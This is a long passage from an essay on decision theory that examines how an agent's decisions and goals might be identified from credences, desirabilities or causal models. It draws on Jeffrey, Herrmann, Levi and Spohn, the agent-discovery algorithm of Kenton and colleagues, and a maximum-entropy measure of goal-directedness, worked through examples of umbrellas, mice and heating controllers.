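An agent's preference between two "or" statements depends on how probable each option is, as well as how desirable. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars than have fine weather next week. But he would rather hear "there will be a nuclear war or fine weather" than "there will be a nuclear war or I will receive a billion dollars". He is very unlikely to receive the money, so the second piece of news would almost certainly mean war. Suppose war has a credence of 0.001 and a desirability of −1,000, fine weather has 0.5 and 1, and the money has 0.000001 and 100. If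 no two of these can happen together, "war or fine weather" has a desirability of about −1, and "war or the money" about −999.

The independence axiom only seems to forbid this reversal, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom is about lotteries, where the theorist can give war the same probability both times. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require the agent to imagine a lottery with nuclear war as a prize.

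Jeffrey's theory also has a representation theorem, proved by Bolker. One of its axioms is that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" must rank between them. Another lets us test whether an agent considers two such propositions equally likely. Suppose she is indifferent between A and B and prefers C, which is incompatible with both. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must think A and B equally likely, since otherwise one of these disjunctions would give her a better chance of C. If her preferences satisfy all the axioms, some credences and desirabilities fit them, but making the credences unique requires further assumptions.

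Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, prefer this framework to Savage's for an agent who regards herself as part of the natural world. They propose that a model should have *richness*, which means including every proposition the agent can consider, even those about herself, and *austerity*, which means including only what she thinks might happen. Savage's framework meets neither requirement, since his agent has no credences about her own acts and has to rank acts she thinks are impossible. One reader replied that Savage's framework could be rich too, if we stretched the definitions of "state" and "act".

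Jeffrey's framework does better, but it doesn't specify which propositions are options. His rule is to choose the act with the highest desirability, and applying it requires already knowing that "no rain", for example, isn't an act. Jeffrey wrote in 1977 that deliberation partly consists of identifying your options, but he didn't model how anyone does this. Herrmann considers this a failure of richness, because the model leaves out some of the agent's reasoning about herself.

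### Can you have a credence about what you are about to do?

The walker can find her decisions among her beliefs only if she has beliefs about them. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that she can have a credence in an option while she is deciding whether to take it, a view Levi puts as "deliberation crowds out prediction". They accept that other people can have credences about what she will do, and that she can have credences about what she will do next week. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes their view from the weaker one that a deliberating agent can't be *certain* what she will choose.

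If Levi and Spohn are right, an agent's model of the world leaves out her present decisions. Spohn accepts this in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*. He thinks an agent's present actions have no causes in her own model of her situation, although they may have many in an observer's model. In this sense, he says, she is free. But such an agent can't discover her options by examining her beliefs, because somebody has put the options into the model from outside.

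In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek points out that such gaps in your credences create others. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and are certain that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. If you can't have a credence that you will go to Iraq, you can't have a credence that she will worry either. Your credences would also have to come and go without relevant evidence. This morning you might think it 50 per cent likely that you will order red wine tonight, but you would have to lose this credence when you start thinking about what to order.

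#### The argument from betting

Levi and Spohn identify credences with betting rates. If you think rain is 50 per cent likely, you should consider 1 a fair price for a bet that pays 2 if it rains.

For example, the walker's two options are worth 5 and 4 units of utility. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that she will take her umbrella, and someone offers her a bet that gains her 1 unit if she takes the umbrella and loses her 1 if she doesn't. She now has four options, since she can take or leave the umbrella and accept or decline the bet.

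| | Take the umbrella | Leave the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on taking it** | 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| **Don't bet** | 5 | 4 |

She should bet and take the umbrella. Even if the bet cost 2, betting and taking the umbrella would be worth 5, as much as taking it without a bet. So it seems she is willing to pay 2 for a bet that pays 2, which gives her a betting rate of 1. Her credence should then be 1, contrary to what we supposed. Levi concludes that if she had credences in her options, she would have to assign credence 0 to any option it would be irrational to take.

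Spohn's version leads to no credence at all, rather than a credence of 1. Suppose the walker can bet on *leaving* her umbrella. Leaving it is worse by 1 than taking it, so she will bet and leave it if she stands to gain more than 1 from the bet. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 is attractive, but one that costs 1 and pays 1.5 isn't, although the ratio of price to prize is the same. So we have no betting rate to identify with her credence.

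Rabinowicz and Hájek reply that credences aren't betting rates in cases like this, because the offer changes what we are trying to measure. The walker may think she is unlikely to leave her umbrella, then change her mind when somebody offers her money to leave it. Rabinowicz adds that Spohn's kind of argument would also rule out credences about future acts, since a large enough prize could change those too. He also objects to Levi's table, because being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do either alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she isn't sure she will change lanes. Similarly, a walker who isn't sure she will take her umbrella shouldn't pay 2 for a bet that pays at most 2.

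I find these replies convincing. If a bet gives you a new reason to do something, your attitude to the bet is poor evidence of how likely you previously thought you were to do it. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* suggests that the two sides often disagree only about words. The ban on act-credences holds if we define credences operationally, as Ramsey did, but we can easily extend his model so that the ban no longer holds.

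#### The argument that act-credences do no work

Spohn calls his main argument an argument from parsimony. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker whether her credence that she will take it is 0.1 or 0.9. Once she has identified the best option, she can predict that she will take it, but this prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it. So a model of her decision can leave the prediction out.

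A reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. But we can prevent it without abolishing act-credences, as long as we never use an act's own probability to calculate its expected utility. Rabinowicz suggests that these credences might even help an agent spend less time on options she is unlikely to choose. Act-credences also affect how desirable other things are. If the walker were 90 per cent sure of taking her umbrella, rain would have a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and would be much less unwelcome than before.

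The philosopher James Joyce has a more important use for an agent's credences about her own acts. He thinks that an agent regards an act as under her control if she is certain that deciding to do it would cause her to do it. To have this belief, she must be able to have credences about her acts. Spohn may be right that these credences don't help her evaluate a given list of options, but she could still need them to know which acts belong on the list.

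#### The argument that there would be nothing left to choose

Levi also argues that an agent with act-credences would have no real choice. Suppose the walker is certain that she will choose rationally and has worked out that taking the umbrella is best. She is then certain that she won't leave it behind. Levi thinks an option is no longer available once the agent is certain she won't choose it. If so, only the best options are ever available, and principles of rational choice never rule out any available option.

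Hájek replies that rational people needn't be certain of their own rationality. Even those who are certain may need time to work out which option is best, and until then they can be uncertain what they will do. He also denies that certainty removes an option. You can be certain that you will order the red wine and still be able to order the white. Joyce agrees, because he thinks an agent controls the evidence about her own acts and could change it by changing her mind.

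Herrmann takes Levi's side on this last point. If you are certain that you won't order the white wine, you expect an ability to order it never to make a difference, so including that ability in your model violates austerity. But he thinks Levi's argument applies only once deliberation is over. Before then, your credences in your options are between 0 and 1 because you may still learn something that would change your mind. Herrmann uses these credences to identify what you control.

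### Credences that track desirability

Herrmann proposes that an agent takes herself to control a set of alternatives when her credences in them track their desirability. Suppose you learn something that makes one alternative more desirable than the others. If you control which alternative comes true, you should become more confident that it will be this one. Otherwise, its greater desirability is no reason to expect it.

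The alternatives must form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true, as with "I take my umbrella" and "I leave it". We also need to distinguish E's being true from the agent's learning E, written L(E). In Herrmann's model, the agent learns only truths, but not every truth. She may also learn nothing, which he represents as learning a tautology.

His strong condition is for complete control. For each member A of the partition, there must be something the agent might learn, E, such that

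1. des(A given E) > des(B given E) for every other member B, and
2. P(A given L(E)) = 1.

Anything she might learn that satisfies the first line for some member must also satisfy the second line. "des(A given E)" means the desirability of A and E both being true.

For example, suppose the walker has a credence of 0.4 in rain. The local radio station broadcasts a warning before half of all rainy days and never before a dry one. She takes her umbrella if she hears a warning and otherwise leaves it.

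| | Credence | What she does | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain, warning** | 0.2 | takes it | 5 |
| **Rain, no warning** | 0.2 | leaves it | 0 |
| **No rain, no warning** | 0.6 | leaves it | 10 |

For "take", let E be the proposition that it will rain. Given rain, taking the umbrella has a desirability of 5 and leaving it has a desirability of 0. If she *learns* that it will rain, she is certain to take it. For "leave", let E be a tautology. Taking the umbrella still has a desirability of 5, but leaving it has a desirability of (0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 10) / 0.8 = 7.5, and if she learns nothing, she is certain to leave it. So she satisfies the strong condition, and by Herrmann's test she sees herself as having complete control over whether she takes her umbrella.

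The weather fails the test. "Rain" never satisfies the first line, because nothing the walker could learn would make rain more desirable to her than no rain.

Most control is less than complete, and Herrmann has a weak condition for such cases. It keeps the first line but replaces the second with two others:

2. P(A given L(E)) > P(A given E), and
3. P(B given L(E)) ≤ P(B given E) for every other member B.

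Again, anything the agent might learn that satisfies the first line for some member must also satisfy the second. The third line matters only if there are more than two alternatives. Without it, the best and worst alternatives could both become more likely while the second best became less likely, and the agent might end up worse off.

Suppose the walker is absent-minded. She takes her umbrella 80 per cent of the time when she hears a warning and 10 per cent of the time when she doesn't. If it rains, there is an even chance that she heard a warning, so her credence that she takes the umbrella given rain is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Her credence that she takes it given that she *learns* it will rain is 0.8. Her credence that she leaves it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76, which rises to 0.9 given that she learns nothing. If she learns nothing, leaving it still has a higher desirability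 than taking it, about 7.1 against 5. She therefore satisfies the weak condition.

Neither condition contains the words "act", "option" or "decision". Someone who knew only the walker's credences and desirabilities could use the conditions to discover that she regards her umbrella, but not the weather, as under her control. The walker could also discover this about herself in the same way.

Herrmann admits that an agent like this never has a moment at which she could do otherwise. Once she has finished learning, she is certain what she will do and has nothing left to decide. Levi contrasts rational agents with "rational automata", who can predict their own choices. Herrmann is willing to accept that we may only be automata in this sense, because we would still deliberate.

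### Wishful thinkers and wedding guests

A wishful thinker also becomes more confident that what he wants will happen. Suppose Tom is going to a wedding that will be held either in a garden, where he would want sunshine, or in a glass-roofed hall, where he would want rain to keep the hall cool. The couple chose the venue by tossing a coin. As soon as Tom learns the venue, he becomes confident that the weather will be what he wants.

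If he doesn't know this about himself, he fails the test, as he should. The conditions concern his *present* credences, and he now thinks sunshine is equally likely whether or not he learns that the wedding is in the garden.

But Tom may already believe that he usually gets the weather he has his heart set on. His credence in sunshine is then higher given that he learns the wedding is in the garden than given only that it is in the garden, and the same goes for rain and the hall. If he has no preference between sunshine and rain until he learns the venue, he satisfies the weak condition. This could be the right result, because the test is meant to identify what someone *takes* himself to control, and Tom seems to think that his wishes affect the weather.

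A guest who isn't wishful at all is harder to explain away. Suppose Tom knows that the organiser writes to the guests about the venue only if the forecast suits it, and that forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time. He thinks that sunshine and rain are equally likely overall, and that the weather had nothing to do with the choice of venue. His credence in sunshine is 0.5 given that the wedding is in the garden, but 0.9 given that he learns it is, because he would learn it only if the forecast were good. Likewise, his credence in rain is 0.5 given that the wedding is in the hall, but 0.9 given that he learns it is. If weather that suits the venue is worth 10 to him and weather that doesn't is worth 0, then sunshine and rain are equally desirable when he has learned nothing, so the first line holds for neither. He satisfies the weak condition for the weather, although he knows that he doesn't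 control it. If forecasts were infallible, he would satisfy the strong condition too.

So the conditions aren't sufficient for taking oneself to be in control. Herrmann leaves the question open. He compares the conditions to the principle of reflection, which requires your current credence in something to equal the credence you expect to have later. Someone who expects to learn rationally will satisfy this principle, but someone else might satisfy it by accident. He also describes a looser version of his test, which only requires situations where you learn E to be more desirable than situations where E is true. He notes that someone who simply enjoys knowing things could pass this version without controlling anything.

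The strong condition isn't necessary either, at least as it stands. Suppose the walker's credence in rain is again 0.6, but the radio station now broadcasts an all-clear before half of all dry days instead of warnings. She leaves her umbrella if she hears the all-clear and otherwise takes it. She has as much control as before and is using it sensibly. But since she now leaves her umbrella only when she knows it will be dry, leaving it has a desirability of 10, while taking it has only 5. The strong condition therefore requires her to be certain to leave it when she has learned nothing. She is instead certain to take it, so she fails the condition.

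Herrmann considers two ways to supplement his account. One comes from Ramsey, who thought that, from our own point of view, our present choices are irrelevant to anything in the past. We could require an agent's credences in the alternatives to be independent of past events. This would exclude the wedding guest, who thinks the weather is related to earlier forecasts. But Herrmann thinks the requirement is far too restrictive, because it would also exclude, for example, a walker who suspects she carries umbrellas because she had cautious parents.

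The other is to replace some of the conditional credences with causal probabilities, which measure how far one thing would bring about another. Reading the organiser's letter doesn't cause sunshine, so the guest would fail. If we made the desirabilities causal as well, which Herrmann raises as a question for future work, the walker waiting for the all-clear would pass. Leaving the umbrella doesn't make the weather dry, so leaving it would be worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it would be the better default.

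This seems to be the more promising repair, but it requires an agent to have beliefs about what causes what before she can pick out her decisions. Jeffrey considered the absence of causal notions the main virtue of his theory.

### The heating controllers

We have to treat the frequencies in the learning controller's log as credences, and closeness to 20 degrees as desirability, to apply Herrmann's original test to it. The log must also record which thermometer readings reached the controller, with any missing temperatures filled in later. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees half the time and at 19.5 the other half, and one reading in five goes missing at random. The room's distances from 20 degrees half an hour later are as follows.

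| | Room at 18 | Room at 19.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Heater on** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Heater off** | 3 | 1.5 |

When a reading is missing, the room ends up an average of 1.75 degrees from the target if the controller turns the heater on, and 2.25 degrees if it turns the heater off. We therefore assume that the controller turns the heater on in these cases.

The switch then satisfies the strong condition. When the room is at 19.5 degrees, "off" is more desirable, and the switch is always off when the controller receives that reading. Over the whole log, the room ends up an average of 1.25 degrees from the target when the switch is on and 1.5 degrees when it is off. "On" is therefore more desirable without a reading, and the switch is always on when a reading is missing. The outdoor temperature would fail the condition, because it doesn't shift to the more desirable value when a reading arrives. So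 with a rich enough log, a programmer could find the column that the controller sets even if nobody had marked it.

The fixed-rule controller has no credences or desirabilities, so there is nothing to test. Its engineer could keep the same log in a notebook and measure desirability by the temperature's distance from 20 degrees. If the device also turned the heater on when a reading was missing, its switch would pass the test, but the desirabilities would be the engineer's.

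The choice of target also affects the result. If the engineer used a target of 25 degrees, "on" would be more desirable at both temperatures. The switch would be off whenever the reading was 19.5, so it would fail. Changing the target can therefore change whether there is a decision, even when the events and their frequencies stay the same.

### Desirability without options

Herrmann's agent can therefore identify her decisions from an ontology that doesn't include decisions. She starts with propositions about rain, umbrellas and what she might learn, and works out which of these propositions she controls. But to do this, she must already find some propositions more desirable than others.

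This is still an advance on deriving utilities from choices, which required identifying the options first. Jeffrey's agent can prefer sunshine to rain without having a choice between them. Her preference is hard for a behaviourist to explain, since nobody can offer her a choice of weather and observe what she picks. But if preferences are real states of mind, as mentalists hold, she can have this one before anyone has identified her options.

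Herrmann's account has more trouble with decisions that the agent's preferences don't settle. The first line in each condition requires one alternative to be strictly more desirable than the others. He says that when two alternatives tie for first place, the agent's deliberation doesn't affect which comes true, and we should treat the matter as something the world settles.

The walker who chose the river path from two equally good routes can still pass the test. She would take the other route if she learned that the path had flooded, and she would take the path if the other route were closed. Her credences follow the routes' desirabilities whenever these differ. But if she hears no such news and settles on the river path, Herrmann's account treats her settling on it the same way as a coin landing heads.

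An agent who was indifferent between all propositions would never pass Herrmann's test. She might have accurate credences about where her legs will carry her and what her hands will pick up, and foresee how each credence would change depending on what she learned, but by that test she wouldn't take herself to control any of these movements.

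## Can decisions be found in a causal model of a system?

Herrmann's test works for someone who already knows what an agent believes and wants. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit board doesn't know this, but she can experiment by holding one part fixed, changing another and seeing what happens to the rest. Causal models describe the results of such experiments, and several researchers have tried to find decisions in these models.

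### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and random noise. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs to each variable from every other variable in its equation. To predict what would happen if somebody set a variable to a certain value, we replace its equation with that value and leave the other equations unchanged. Causal modellers call this an *intervention*.

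Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the example of a genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Of those with the lesion, 80 per cent smoke and 50 per cent get cancer. Of those without it, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Then 42 per cent of smokers get cancer (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1), but only 18 per cent of non-smokers do. If we *made* everyone smoke, 30 per cent would get cancer, the same as if we made everyone stop.

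Evidential decision theorists use the first pair of percentages, and causal decision theorists use the figure under intervention. Sjölander defines both theories in these terms, but he himself has to label smoking as the act. We could also intervene on the lesion in the model, even though nobody chooses her genes.

A coin could determine who smokes, and the equations would make the same predictions as if a person had decided, so an intervention doesn't presuppose a decision by somebody outside the model. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) does include an outside decision-maker, a "Normative Agent" for each causal system, who decides how to set the variables. An experimenter usually does make decisions about her experiment, but she is looking for decisions made within the system she is modeling.

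### A variable for every mechanism

In the simplest example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It sets off left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. An ordinary causal model has three variables: the direction in which the mouse sets off, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese. The direction seems to be a decision and the square doesn't, but nothing in the model marks this difference.

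Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the square is the probability of slipping, and the mechanism for the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism for the direction is whatever rule determines which way the mouse sets off.

Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. For example, altitude affects air temperature the same way in every country, however mountainous. But the mouse's rule isn't independent of the other mechanisms. If the mouse sets off right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and we can work out the other cases the same way.

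| | Sets off right | Sets off left |
|---|---|---|
| **Slips 1 time in 4, cheese usually on the right** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Slips 3 times in 4, cheese usually on the right** | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Slips 1 time in 4, cheese usually on the left** | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Slips 3 times in 4, cheese usually on the left** | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that knew about these changes would set off left in the middle two cases. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of sensitivity to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

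The mouse must have a chance to find out what has changed. An experimenter could put it in the same three squares again and again. To intervene on a mechanism, she changes the ice for every run and records the mouse's rule once it has finished learning. To intervene on an ordinary variable, she interferes in a single run after that, for example by carrying the mouse to the left-hand square. The mouse then cannot adapt to the change.

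### Finding the decision

The algorithm starts with the results of every possible intervention on a list of variables, which somebody has sorted into ordinary variables and mechanisms. Nobody has to say which variables are decisions or what the goal is.

The experimenter begins by finding the arrows. For each pair of variables, she holds all the others fixed and varies one of the pair. If the second variable in the pair changes, she draws an arrow to it from the first. She finds arrows from the probability of slipping and the location of the cheese to the mouse's rule. There is no arrow from the location of the cheese to the probability of slipping, because the ice is equally slippery wherever the cheese is.

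Next, she has to separate what the mouse cares about for its own sake from what matters to it only as a means, which she does by cutting connections in the model. Suppose she hands out cheese at random, regardless of which square the mouse reaches. If she then makes the ice more slippery, the mouse has no reason to change direction. Its rule responded to the ice only because its position affected whether it got the cheese. No other variable in the model depends on the cheese, so she has no connection to cut after it, and the mouse's rule still responds to where the cheese is.

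She also has to check that the mouse responds to the cheese's location because of what its movement achieves. She arranges for the mouse to land in a random square, whichever way it sets off, and then moves the cheese. The mouse's rule stays the same, because the direction it sets off in no longer affects where it lands. If the rule still changed, the cheese's location would have to be affecting it in some other way.

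Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* if it passes both tests. Here, the only terminal arrow runs from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's rule. The algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. So the direction is a decision and getting the cheese is a utility. No terminal arrow enters or leaves the mechanism for the square, so the square is a chance variable. In larger models, decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. If no mechanism responds to any other, there are no agents.

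If we define decisions and goals in terms of each other, we learn nothing unless we add a claim we can check independently, and these experiments let us add one. For example, a stream carries off the lightest pebble in a pile, but it would do the same whatever happened to the pebble downstream. So there is no terminal arrow, and the stream has neither a decision nor a goal.

The algorithm always finds decisions and utilities together, however, because each terminal arrow links one to the other. A creature that was indifferent to everything would have no reason to adapt, so the algorithm would find no decisions in it. The walker with two equally good routes passes this test, as she passed Herrmann's, but neither test explains why she settled on the river path.

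### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm labels every variable correctly under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and different agents have different utilities.
- Agents maximise expected utility whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- When several rules are equally good, an agent chooses between them in a fixed order of preference, so it doesn't switch without a reason.
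- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its immediate causes in any way she likes.

Suppose a decision affects a utility through a chain of other variables. The experimenter makes each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so the utility is 1 if the agent chooses "yes" and 0 if it chooses "no". The agent chooses "yes". When the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent switches to "no", so she draws an arrow. If she disconnects the decision from everything that depends on it, all rules are equally good and the agent never switches, so the arrow is terminal.

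Some agents don't maximise. Imagine a mouse that sets off right as long as doing so gives it at least a 25 per cent chance of cheese. It would set off right in all four rows of the table, so an experimenter who tried only those would find no decision. She would find a decision if she removed the ice and put the cheese on the left for certain.

The assumption that only decisions have terminal arrows pointing to them is harder to test, because it rules out false positives in advance. For example, the wings of a moth population may come to match the bark the moths rest on. If the bark became darker, later generations would be darker too. If birds hunted by smell, the wings would stop adapting to the bark, because colour would no longer affect survival. The algorithm would therefore label wing colour a decision and survival a utility. We could say that natural selection is an agent in the relevant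 sense, or that the algorithm has made a mistake. We can't use the theorem to choose between these views, because it assumes that only decisions adapt in this way.

Kenton and colleagues also describe cases that violate the first assumption. If a robot and a human share a utility, as when the robot is trying to help the human get what she wants, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. In another case, an agent's choice affects her own payoff only because someone else changes his policy in response to hers. The algorithm labels her choice and her payoff as chance variables, and so misses her decision.

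### Rewiring the heating controllers

We can model either heating controller with three variables: the position of the switch, the heat the device gives out and the temperature of the room half an hour later. As before, the room warms by 3 degrees with the heater on and cools by 1 with it off. Now suppose an electrician replaces the heater with an air conditioner, so the room cools by 5 degrees with the switch on and by 1 with it off.

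Only the learning controller adapts to such a change. Once its log contains enough new entries, it estimates that a room at 18 degrees will fall to 13 with the switch on and 17 with it off. It now turns the switch on only above 23 degrees, instead of below 19. The fixed-rule controller follows the same rule however the switch is wired, so the algorithm finds no decision in that controller.

The remaining tests work for the learning controller as they did for the mouse. If the device stood outdoors, where it couldn't affect the room, the controller would stop responding to the wiring, so the heat is only a means. Suppose that, with the original heater, the room warmed by 3 degrees with the heater off and 7 with it on during a hot spell. The controller would then turn the heater on only below 15 degrees. If the switch weren't connected to anything, the two estimates would always be equal, and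 the controller would leave the switch off, hot spell or not. So the switch is a decision and the temperature of the room is a utility. Calling the temperature a utility means that it matters, but doesn't specify which temperature is best. We would have to work that out from where the controller switches.

We also have to give the learning controller time to adapt. According to Kenton and colleagues, measuring a mechanism exactly would require infinitely many runs.

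Suppose the engineer now stops the learning controller from adding to its log. The controller no longer adapts to rewiring, so it fails the test. Yet it still estimates where each switch position would lead and picks the better one, which looks much like deciding. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar result for AI systems that learn by trial and error. On their account, the training process is an agent, but the trained system generally isn't one once its policy is frozen.

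Perhaps the frozen controller would adapt if we told it about the air conditioner by correcting its estimates. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when somebody informs them of a change. But to extend this to controllers, we need to know which alterations inform a system and which rebuild it. We could also make the fixed-rule controller behave suitably by rewriting its rule as "on above 23", but it would be odd to call that informing it. The difference seems to be that the learning controller has estimates about what the switch does, while nothing in the fixed-rule controller is about that. If so, the distinction relies on something like the concept of belief.

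### Should the designer count?

The engineer who built the fixed-rule controller would have given it a different rule if he had known it would run an air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

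Whether the switch's rule adapts depends on when we change the wiring. If we change it after the engineer has finished, the rule stays the same. If we tell him about the change before he starts, he writes a different rule. We have to mention the engineer to explain why the heater tends to come on when the room is cold. But he decided on the rule once and doesn't decide again every half hour. Whether the device is making a decision tonight doesn't seem to depend on how he would have built it had the wiring been different, especially if he has since died.

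If we include designers in the model, thermometers can count as well. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and whether its readings are correct. The labels depend on which of these variables we include.

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Blueprint, thermometer, correctness** | blueprint | correctness |
| **Thermometer, correctness** | thermometer | correctness |
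| **Blueprint, thermometer** | blueprint | thermometer |

They find all three models reasonable and conclude that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables. This also bears on our problem with Powell's definition, which seemed to count a controller's signal as a decision but gave no good reason to exclude a thermometer's reading. The adaptation test treats the two devices alike, because neither adapts once built and both would have been different if their designers had needed something else.

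Modellers have to choose the variables themselves, because the algorithm can't. Kenton and colleagues advise them to include whatever an agent might influence or value, and to know how to measure and set each variable. They also advise that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another.

### What does it mean to change a mechanism?

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, instead use mechanism variables to distinguish decision theories by what each does with the graph. They label the decision and the utility themselves. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism for the chooser's decision is her rule for choosing, and the predictor's method of prediction depends on this rule.

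Evidential decision theorists treat the decision as evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction and the money. Causal decision theorists intervene on the decision, which cuts its connection to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. Functional decision theorists intervene on the rule, so the prediction changes too. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes this as altering a logical fact about how the agent's decision function behaves, rather than a physical fact about her body. All three need to know which variable is the decision before they can evaluate it.

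MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli also discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program, one of which is you. You would do best if you defected and the other copy cooperated, but you would rather both cooperated than both defected. Changing your policy could mean changing what the code does only in your case, which leaves the other copy as it was, or changing what the code does wherever it runs, which changes the other copy too. These two interpretations lead to different causal graphs, although the physical situation is the same.

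Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for finding decisions takes the results of interventions on mechanisms as its input, so somebody has to specify what each intervention consists of before the algorithm can run.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They redraw the mouse example with the location of the cheese as an ordinary variable that the mouse can observe. The algorithm then finds an agent if we label some variables as mechanisms and no agent if we don't, although both models describe the same mouse.

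We might try to use this to make the fixed-rule controller count as an agent. At 18 degrees, turning the heater on leaves the room nearer to 20 than leaving it off would, while at 19.5 it leaves the room further from 20. If we call the starting temperature a mechanism, because it determines what the switch achieves, the controller seems to adapt to it. But if we disconnect the heater, the controller still turns the switch on in a cold room and off in a warm one, even though the switch no longer affects the temperature. So the arrow isn't terminal, and relabelling doesn't create a decision in this case.

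MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need mechanism variables. Following Dennett, they count a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has a goal. To apply the measure, we choose a candidate decision and a utility function. For each expected utility that the system could achieve, we find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This gives us a prediction for every level of competence, and we keep the one that best fits what the system actually does. For a single decision between *n* options, the score is

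MEG = average of [log q(option taken, given what the system observes) − log(1/n)],

where *q* is the probability that the best prediction gives. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", entropy being a measure of randomness. If there are several decisions, we add up their scores.

For example, suppose the mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random behaviour with this expected utility is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Predicting the mouse's moves with this probability gives an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting them with a coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum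 for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

The score doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale, and it is always 0 for a goal that the system can't affect. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also prove that if a decision can affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable as towards the later one, provided we allow any utility function over each. So if somebody is working towards a result next week that she can affect only through what happens tomorrow, we should be able to find evidence of it in what she does about tomorrow.

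They tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without going over a cliff. A wind sometimes blew the agent towards the edge. The agent's score fell almost to zero as they made it move at random more often. They then kept its behaviour optimal but made the task easier by adding goal squares.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual goal | Estimated score for the best-fitting goal |
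|---|---|---|
| **1** | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| **2** | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| **3** | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| **4** | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy, more ways of behaving achieve it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. This explains why the score for the actual goal is much lower with several goal squares than with one, although it rises slightly with the fourth. The estimates for the best-fitting goal hardly change, because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares and so behaves as if it wanted only those. These estimates come from a neural network that may miss the best fit, which is why the first estimate is lower than the score for the actual goal.

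By this measure, the two heating controllers are equally goal-directed. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees half the time and 19.5 the other half, and utility is closeness to 20. Each controller always picks the better switch position, so each scores 0.69. Then suppose somebody connects the air conditioner, and the room stays below 19 degrees. The learning controller leaves the switch off and still scores 0.69. The fixed-rule controller always turns the switch on, which is always worse, but it also scores 0.69 because the measure scores consistent failure the same as consistent success. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues mention that we could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

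We also have to decide which goals to consider. If goals can be about the system's own actions, any fixed rule gets the maximum score. The fixed-rule controller, for instance, would count as perfectly directed towards having its switch on below 19 degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues avoid this by excluding a system's actions from the variables its goals can be about. They also suggest that measuring a system under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from goals that only happen to fit its behaviour, but leave this for future work.

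### Taking utilities out of the graph

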